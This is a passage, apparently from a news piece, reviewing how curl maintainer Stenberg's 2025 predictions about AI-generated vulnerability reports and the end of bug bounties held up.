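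Stenberg's forecasts from 2025 were less accurate. In July he expected people to lose interest in asking chatbots for flaws in curl if there were no rewards. Careless reporters apparently did, but the total number of reports rose. In August he suspected that leaving HackerOne would not change much. The month on GitHub was too short to test this, and the effects of the move can't be separated from those of ending the rewards. In October, after the first long lists from AI scanners, he wrote that he did not consider the new tools a revolution. Seven months later he said they had put curl under pressure that the project had never experienced in almost thirty years.
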